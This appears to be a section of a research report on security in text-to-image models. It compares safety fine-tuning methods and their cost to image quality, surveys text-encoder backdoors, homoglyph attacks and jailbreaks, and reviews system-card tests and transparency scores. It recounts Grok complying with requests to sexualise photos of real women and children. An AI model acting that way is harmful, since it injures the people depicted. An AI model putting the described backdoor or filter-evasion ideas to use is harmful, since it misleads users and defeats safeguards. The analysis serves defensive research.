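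DES, which retrains the text encoder, is the clearest case of hidden damage. Its FID was better than the original model's, but its TIFA score fell by 4.7 points, and its score on food questions fell from 84.1 to 71.1. The word "illusion" fits the other methods less well. SafeCLIP, MACE and AdvUnlearn (the adversarial training method for erased models) lost the most on TIFA, but they also did worse on FID and CLIP score, so a careful reader of those scores would have noticed the damage.

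Yousaf and colleagues trace the damage to the text encoder. Safety training pulls harmless prompts closer together, so the encoder loses some of the distinctions between them. They measure the spread of a set of prompts as

S = average of |z − z̄|²

where z is a prompt's embedding, scaled to length 1, and z̄ is the average embedding. If two prompts start at (1, 0) and (0, 1), the spread is 0.50. If training moves them to (0.96, 0.28) and (0.28, 0.96), it falls to 0.23, or 46% of the original. For DES the spread was 80% of the original, and for AdvUnlearn, which lost more on TIFA, it was 72%.

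Their own method, SAGE, adds two terms to DES. One penalises any loss of spread, and the other preserves the similarities between neighbouring prompts. The first term alone raised the TIFA score from 71.6 to 74.5, which is stronger evidence than a correlation that lost spread causes the damage. With both terms, SAGE came within a point of the original model and blocked nearly as many attacks as DES.

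These results don't support a fixed trade-off between safety and quality. SafeCLIP was worse than SAGE on every measure, so much of the loss in quality came from the method rather than from safety itself. The four variants of DES and SAGE that Yousaf and colleagues tried still showed a small trade-off. As the TIFA score rose from 71.6 to 74.5, 75.4 and 76.0, attack success rose from 1.0% to 1.1%, 1.2% and 1.7%. The main tests covered only sexual content and a model from 2022.

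Nobody has yet tested Friedrich and colleagues' filtered models with a benchmark like TIFA. Filtering removes pictures before training rather than altering an existing encoder. Losing 1.2% of the pictures seems unlikely to affect how well a model draws the right number of vases, but it might affect subjects close to the filtered ones, such as medical illustrations. Testing SafeCLIP is more important, because it looked harmless by FID and CLIP score when Friedrich and colleagues trained a generator with it from the start, but did great damage when Yousaf and colleagues put it into a finished model.

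### Adding a separate safety module

Meng and colleagues try to avoid the trade-off by leaving the original model untouched. They argue that safe and unsafe concepts overlap inside a model, so removing one damages the other, a cost they call the safety tax. Their module, SafePatch, is a trainable copy of part of the image generator that runs alongside it. At each denoising step, the system adds the module's correction to the original prediction:

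ε̃ = ε(z, t, c) + S(z, t, c, s)

Here ε is the frozen model's predicted noise, S is the correction, and s is an instruction such as "Add clothes to the person". The correction starts at zero and changes gradually during training. Meng and colleagues trained the module on unsafe prompts paired with safe pictures of the same scene, so it would learn to change only what made the scene unsafe. They also included ordinary pictures to teach it to do nothing when a prompt is harmless.

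On a large collection of user-written prompts, SafePatch reduced the unsafe share of Stable Diffusion 1.4's pictures from 27% to 7%. On ordinary captions, the model with SafePatch scored slightly better than the original on both CLIP score (31.46 compared with 31.28) and FID (24.90 compared with 25.22, where lower is better). Disguised prompts were harder to handle. Under one attack, 24% of the pictures for violent prompts were still unsafe, compared with 96% for the original model.

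Meng and colleagues conclude that SafePatch largely avoids the safety tax, but they measured quality only with FID, CLIP score and another measure of overall similarity. DES also seemed to lose almost no quality when measured by FID and CLIP score. A module that doesn't interfere with harmless prompts should do better on TIFA than a retrained encoder, but that still needs testing. SafePatch also takes more computation for every picture because it runs an extra network. As with SafeText, anyone who runs the model themselves can undo the protection, in this case by leaving out the module. Filtering the training data gives weaker protection, but nobody can remove that protection by deleting a file.

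## Whether security was neglected, and why

When Struppek and colleagues introduced backdoors for text encoders in 2022, they complained that text-to-image models had become hugely popular while people neglected their security. The complaint combines three claims:

1. Early researchers did much less work on security than on image quality.
2. Security still gets too little attention.
3. The risk was serious enough to make this shortfall unjustified.

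The last claim doesn't follow from the other two. If attacks were rare and mostly harmless, researchers may have been right to work on something else.

### Research up to 2024

In their homoglyph paper, also from 2022, Struppek and colleagues wrote that earlier research on image generators had mainly aimed at better pictures and better handling of complex prompts, and cited eight papers as examples. They knew of only a few attacks on systems that combine text and images. They named four, only two of which concerned image generators: Millière's invented words and their own encoder backdoor. The other two were a poisoning attack on CLIP-like models and a study of private information leaking from CLIP.

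These examples give only a rough idea of the balance because the researchers picked them. A proper test would count the papers on quality and on security each year. The 2024 survey by Zhang and colleagues comes a little closer, because they searched more systematically, looking through nine leading conferences and adding notable preprints. They called it the first survey of attacks and defences for text-to-image diffusion models, and cited six earlier surveys of these models that covered other subjects, such as image quality and control over the output.

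Zhang and colleagues found only three methods for "untargeted" attacks, which subtly change a prompt so that the picture no longer matches it. Only one worked without access to the model's internals. Their definition also covers the homoglyph attack that removed Big Ben from a picture in 2022, but they didn't count it. They also selected papers for quality and novelty, and their classification covers attacks through the prompt but not backdoors planted in a model.

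Both groups had a reason to emphasise the gap, because a paper looks more important if it enters a neglected field and a survey looks more useful if nobody has written one before. In *Rickrolling the Artist*, Struppek and colleagues mention neglect in the summary, then make the stronger claim in the introduction that nobody has yet investigated the security of these models. The claim may still be true, and reviewers could have objected if they knew of a large earlier literature, but it is weaker evidence than the same statement from someone with nothing to gain.

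The systems were also new, which is an innocent reason for the early shortage of research. Stable Diffusion became public in 2022 and, according to Zhang and colleagues, had more than 10 million users within two months. Security research could hardly have kept up with that growth. Struppek and colleagues published both of their papers in 2022.

Researchers had also studied problems other than image quality. *Rickrolling the Artist* cites five works on ethical and legal problems. The homoglyph paper describes one study that found violent, pornographic and racist material in a large training dataset, and another in which Stable Diffusion drew ethnic stereotypes for words such as "terrorist" and "thug". This early work dealt with harm that models cause without an attacker.

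Attacks were foreseeable, though. Researchers had already planted backdoors in image classifiers, video recognisers and several other kinds of model. They had also attacked CLIP-style training, although this took hundreds of GPU hours per model. Struppek and colleagues cut the time to a couple of minutes by altering an encoder that was already trained. So the first claim is probably true, but it describes a gap of months or a few years in a very young field.

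### What has grown since, and what hasn't

Jailbreaks and backdoors are no longer neglected in academic research. By 2025 the BackdoorDM benchmark compared nine backdoor methods, and at least a dozen more papers on backdoors in image models appeared in 2026. Work on jailbreaks began to expand earlier. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues cited nine defences against harmful prompts, of which three check or correct the prompt and six change the model's internal workings.

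Defences against noisy prompts have developed more slowly. Zhang and colleagues cite four methods that help models correctly draw everything in prompts with several objects and attributes, but they describe work on ungrammatical prompts with small errors as "underexplored". Homoglyph unlearning covered only five characters, and LEAF, published in 2025, gave only partial protection.

Research on newer designs also lags. Stable Diffusion was a good model to study in 2024 because it was so widely used. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that it had produced over 12 billion images, or 80% of all AI images on the internet. At the rate Mediasat reports, OpenAI's users now make that many in three weeks. Yet many studies from 2025 and 2026 still use Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5 as their main target. Exceptions include the backdoor tests on models with several text encoders.

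Security work inside companies is harder to judge, because a developer may regularly test attacks on its own product and publish nothing about them. Outsiders can see only the tests companies report, the rankings they compete in and whatever else they disclose.

### What leaderboards and HEIM measure

Leaderboards for image models mostly rank them by human preference. People see two pictures made from the same prompt and choose the better one. The operator turns these votes into an Elo rating, a system that comes from chess. On the usual scale, the expected share of wins for model A against model B is

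1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

where A and B are the two ratings. In June 2026, for example, Google's comparison gave an OpenAI model 1,122 points for general text-to-image work and Google's own new model 1,059. A lead of 63 points means that people should prefer OpenAI's picture about 59% of the time.

A rating based on voters' comparisons of pictures depends on the competing models and the prompts. It also doesn't test security, because the prompts are ordinary ones. If one comparison in 10,000 used a prompt containing a backdoor trigger, losing all of those comparisons would barely change a model's ranking.

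HEIM, a broader benchmark that researchers at Stanford and elsewhere published in 2023, includes robustness among the twelve aspects of image models it covers, along with others such as image quality, originality, bias, toxicity and efficiency. Its robustness test makes harmless changes to prompts, such as typing errors, and checks whether the pictures still fit. This measures robustness to accidental changes, but the test doesn't search for the most damaging change and can't reveal a backdoor whose trigger it doesn't include. Still, developers have had a public way to report robustness for about three years, and their Elo ratings are easier to find than their robustness results.

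### What the system cards test

OpenAI publishes more about attacks on its image products than Google does. It breaks down the results of its adversarial test of ChatGPT Images 2.5 by kind of content. The table shows the results for Sunburst, the larger of the two models, and, for comparison, the share of forbidden pictures that Images 2.0 would have shown.

| Kind of content | Harmless picture | Blocked | Forbidden picture shown | Shown by Images 2.0 |
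|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 2.07% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 1.93% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 1.51% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 1.06% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% | 2.56% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 2.54% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 2.45% |

Protection against sexual content depends almost entirely on blocking, while most of the political prompts produced harmless pictures without being blocked. A new way past the filters would therefore probably do the most damage in the sexual category, even though that category's failure rate is among the lowest.

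None of the differences between the last two columns is statistically significant. Some categories may also be very small. All the percentages for extremism are multiples of 1/39, so that test may have used as few as 39 prompts. If so, zero failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 7%.

OpenAI tested Images 2.6, released in November 2026, on 3,077 difficult prompts, according to Arab48's *تشات جي بي تي" يحصل على أدوات جديدة لإنشاء الصور المتحركة وتحريرها* (2026). The Sunburst model would have shown a forbidden picture for 1.72% of them (about 53) and the faster Flare model for 2.14% (about 66). These rates are higher than the published totals for version 2.5, but OpenAI compared the two versions directly and found no significant overall difference. The new version also makes animated GIFs, in which the movement can break a rule even if every frame looks harmless.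 OpenAI added stricter limits for GIFs but admits that such violations are still hard to detect.

These are real adversarial tests of the whole product, but they all concern forbidden content. The card for version 2.5 reports no test of noisy prompts, look-alike characters, backdoors or poisoned data. If a stray letter in a prompt copied from someone else made the model draw a bird instead of a boat, the evaluation would count the picture as harmless.

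OpenAI also gave its image models questions used to measure a language model's dangerous knowledge of biology and hacking, and told the models to draw their reasoning and answers as text in a picture. They stayed below OpenAI's thresholds for high risk. This tested what a determined user could learn from the models, not whether an attacker could manipulate them.

Google's reporting favours quality over safety much more heavily. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026) gives 130 quality scores, in 13 rows for ten models or settings, on tasks ranging from visual design to editing doodles. The card has no numerical safety results. It mentions automated tests, reviews before release and specialists who deliberately looked for weaknesses, and refers readers to the underlying language model's card for details. Google DeepMind's *Imagen 4 Model Card* gives its safety result only in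 words, stating that the model did as well as its predecessor or better in safety tests during development.

The same emphasis continues with Nano Banana 2.1, which Google released in autumn 2026. Clubic's *Google lance Nano Banana 2.1* reports ratings of 1,050 for the new model, 990 for Nano Banana 2 and 935 for the Pro version. All three ratings come from Google's own evaluations, and no independent tests were available at launch.

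Outside testers have filled some of the gap for earlier versions. XSafeAI's *A Safety Report* found that Nano Banana Pro produced safe results for 52% of prompts on the T2ISafety benchmark, and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 for 40%. Google's model tended to draw a milder version of what was requested. Seedream relied on blocking, and when a prompt got past its filters, the picture was often highly toxic. These figures are not comparable with OpenAI's failure rates of one or two per cent, because the prompts and the definitions of "unsafe" differ. A customer who read only Google's cards would not learn that an outside test had judged almost half of Nano Banana Pro's results unsafe.

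### Midjourney's 14 out of 100

Midjourney discloses less than either company. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI developers on 100 indicators, each worth one point. The average was about 41. Midjourney and xAI, which makes Grok, tied for last place with 14.

Ten of the indicators deal with risks and their mitigation. Stanford CRFM, the research centre that produces the index, gives Midjourney V7 zero on all ten in its *Midjourney Transparency Report*. The company had published no list of the risks it considered, no results of risk tests and no names of outside evaluators. It had also disclosed nothing about its safeguards, how well they worked or how it protected the model from theft.

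A zero means that the index team found too little public information to award the point. Midjourney didn't submit a report, so the team searched for the information itself. The company may well test its model carefully and keep the results private.

The scoring rules reward disclosure, whether or not a developer's security is good. A developer can earn the points for mitigation by stating openly that it does nothing to mitigate risk, and the point for theft prevention by stating that it has no measures to prevent theft. A company that had no protections and said so could therefore score five out of five on indicators where Midjourney scored zero. Midjourney's score is good evidence that customers and researchers can't check its security, but poor evidence that the security is bad.

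The index also does not allow a fair comparison with other image generators, because Midjourney V7 is the only dedicated image generator among the models it covers (Stanford CRFM, 2025). OpenAI's score is for o3 and Google's is for Gemini 2.5, both of which are mainly language models.

The general trend looks bad too, since the average score fell by 17 points in a year. Part of the drop comes from a change in the test. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team replaced some indicators and made others stricter. But companies also cooperated less, and only 30% of those contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before.

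The claim that security still gets too little attention is right about noisy prompts, newer designs and what companies disclose, but out of date for academic work on jailbreaks and backdoors.

### Was the shortfall unjustified?

The strongest case against more security research is that people have caused plenty of harm without any skill. In early January 2026, users of the social network X got its chatbot, Grok, to turn photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images. Many asked for it in a public reply to the photograph, and did not need invented words, hidden characters or tampered encoders.

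The official responses concerned the content Grok produced. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation into whether X had met its legal duties to protect people from illegal material. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. X first restricted the public feature to paying subscribers, then announced that it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. A better defence against adversarial prompts would have done little to protect the victims, because Grok was complying with plain requests.

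*Google's New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader* (Chomnalez and Rubinson, 2025) reports that the company NewsGuard asked Nano Banana Pro for pictures to support 30 false claims about politicians, public health and well-known brands. The model produced pictures for all 30. By contrast, there are no documented victims of backdoored image generators.

So a company with a limited budget should first make its product refuse obvious requests. Once it has, jailbreaks matter more. If users make a million harmful requests and half succeed, they get 500,000 harmful pictures. A better filter that cuts the success rate to 5% leaves 50,000 pictures and 950,000 refused requests. If the users behind a tenth of those refused requests copy a jailbreak from the web that works 90% of the time, they produce another 85,500 pictures, and jailbreaks then cause most of the harm. The numbers are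 invented, but they show why the Grok case doesn't make research on jailbreaks pointless. OpenAI's filters already stop most plain requests, so people who want forbidden pictures from its products have more reason to look for a way around them.

The lack of known victims is weak evidence that backdoors are harmless, because a backdoor can go unnoticed, whereas a jailbreak produces a shocking picture that someone may report. Nobody can estimate the harm well, which is a reason to investigate further before concluding that it is small.

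Even a modest risk can justify a precaution that takes almost no effort, such as publishing a checksum for every official encoder. OpenAI already runs thousands of prompts through an automated evaluation, so it could easily repeat its tests with a few typos and look-alike letters in each prompt. Leaving out such steps is difficult to defend. The case for expensive measures, such as retraining an image generator around a multilingual encoder, is much less clear when known attacks on the weakness this would address have hardly gone beyond the laboratory.

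The third claim is therefore right about precautions that took little effort and unproven for the rest. "Neglect" suggests that people ignored a danger they should have acted on. That seems fair to say of a company that releases an image editor without basic refusals, but harsh to say of academics who, in 2022, hadn't yet studied how typing errors affect a model that was a few months old.

### Convenient scores and the missing correct answer

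One proposed cause is that image quality is easy to score. A researcher can compute FID or CLIP score automatically for thousands of pictures and use a single number to show that a new model beats the old one. If this explains the neglect, security research should grow wherever it has an equally convenient metric. Jailbreaks and backdoors fit the prediction, because both can be measured by attack success rate and both have attracted a lot of work.

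Convenience of measurement explains the neglect of noisy prompts less well. HEIM offered a robustness score in 2023, and a year later Zhang and colleagues still found too little work on defences. Google's ratings also come from people comparing pictures side by side, which takes far more effort than computing a CLIP score. Convenience probably influenced what academics published, but it doesn't explain Google's choices.

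A related suggestion is that security is hard to measure because a prompt has no single correct image. A classifier's label is either right or wrong, whereas a thousand different pictures could all be good answers to "a boat on a lake". This is why Struppek and colleagues gave no success rate for their encoder backdoors. One of the measures they used instead doesn't involve pictures at all:

z = (average similarity of triggered prompts − average similarity of clean prompts) / variance for clean prompts

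If a backdoor sends every triggered prompt to the same target, the embeddings of unrelated prompts should become unusually similar. For example, if pairs of clean prompts have an average similarity of 0.3 with a variance of 0.01, and adding the trigger raises the average to 0.9, dividing the increase by the variance gives a score of (0.9 − 0.3)/0.01 = 60. This score indicates a large change in the encoder, but it doesn't measure whether a user would see the attacker's picture.

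If this explanation is right, researchers should prefer attacks with an obvious result, and they seem to. Many studies of safeguards deal only with nudity, which a detector can count, and Zhang and colleagues found few attacks whose only goal was a wrong picture. The difficulty should also fade as vision-language models get better at answering questions about pictures, and recent backdoor studies use such models as judges.

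The lack of a single correct image for each prompt can't fully explain why robustness was neglected, because researchers faced the same problem when measuring quality. They dealt with it by comparing large sets of pictures or by asking people which picture they preferred. They could have put the same effort into measuring robustness.

### Closed models

If secrecy held researchers back, they should have concentrated on the models they could inspect and known much less about the rest. This prediction has the best support, since research did focus on Stable Diffusion, which is open. Struppek and colleagues could not fix DALL·E 2's random starting noise, so they couldn't reliably tell how much of a change in the picture came from a foreign letter in the prompt and how much came from chance. They could measure the letter's effect in Stable Diffusion by using the same noise for the prompt with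 and without the letter.

Access has not improved everywhere. Midjourney also scored zero on the two indicators for whether a developer explains how outside researchers can get free credits or special access.

But the secrecy of closed models helps explain which systems researchers studied more than how much attention they gave to security. Outsiders can still attack a closed product by sending it prompts, as researchers have done in several jailbreak studies. Secrecy also can't explain why researchers kept using Stable Diffusion 1.4 after newer open models became available. More likely reasons are habit, lower computing requirements and the wish to compare results with older papers, though this is a guess.

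### Commercial rewards

Better pictures bring in customers quickly. The first version of Nano Banana attracted over 10 million new users to Google's Gemini app within weeks, according to *Nano Banana 2 Ups Performance/Price*. After the Pro version topped the leaderboards, OpenAI brought forward the launch of GPT Image 1.5, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called for a "code red" effort to catch up with Google. The absence of a backdoor in a text encoder is invisible, unlike an improvement in picture quality, which customers can see at once.

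If money is the cause, companies can be expected to invest in quality and in preventing embarrassing failures, and to do less about hidden weaknesses. The published cards fit this pattern. So do the scores of the five companies in Wan and colleagues' index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. All five scored in the middle, which Wan and colleagues interpret to mean that they want to avoid a very low rank but have little incentive to excel. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored considerably higher than those that sell to consumers, perhaps because business customers ask more questions before they buy.

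Rewards can also favour safety. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* notes that OpenAI emphasised its monitoring when it presented Images 2.0, as pressure from regulators grew. An earlier launch doesn't prove that anyone dropped a safety test. Direct evidence would have to come from budgets. The transparency index includes a question about how developers divide computing power among teams, but Midjourney, for one, hasn't answered it.

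Commercial pressure explains little about university research, since universities don't sell image models. Academic researchers compete for publications, and finding a new attack is now a good way to get published.

### Responsibility split among suppliers

An open image system may combine parts from several suppliers, each of whom can assume that someone else has checked them.

This should leave the largest security gaps where one party hands something to another. Two findings are consistent with this. The adapter-sharing sites apparently don't check weights, and Microsoft dismissed the altered pictures that fooled its captioning service.

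Google's model card for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image refers readers to the card for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for its architecture, training data and further safety details. Google tested a third model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, for the most severe risks, and reasoned that a less capable model was unlikely to be more dangerous. That reasoning is sensible for dangerous knowledge, but it wouldn't work for a backdoor or an odd reaction to foreign letters, because a weaker model can easily have a flaw that a stronger one lacks.

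If split responsibility caused the neglect, companies that build every part themselves should check more thoroughly for tampering than those that assemble parts from others. We can't compare the two groups without published results on backdoors or poisoning from both, so this cause remains plausible but mostly unproven.

### Security as content moderation

Companies may also have defined security too narrowly. If they think it means keeping forbidden images from users, they will organise their tests by type of content and overlook attacks that produce the wrong image without breaking a content rule.

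The system cards match this prediction closely. OpenAI divides its test into nine groups, eight of them named after a kind of content or behaviour. Jailbreak attempts appear only in the ninth, "other", alongside things like religious satire. Google's safety policies for Gemini list child abuse material, hate speech, dangerous content, harassment, sexually explicit content and bad medical advice. These policies don't cover a look-alike letter that removes Big Ben from a picture of London or a backdoor that turns every cola into a Pepsi.

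It is less certain that this narrow view caused the neglect. The teams that write system cards may know about backdoors and leave them to colleagues in computer security, who rarely publish their tests. The emphasis on content may also be a reasonable response to outside pressure. After the Grok images spread, governments demanded that the pictures stop, and a year of work on homoglyphs would have done little to meet that demand.

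In practice, the narrow view can let attacks go unnoticed. A moderation team can count forbidden pictures because users report them and classifiers look for them. When an attack produces a harmless picture of the wrong thing, the user probably blames the model and tries again, so the company gets no complaint that would lead it to investigate.
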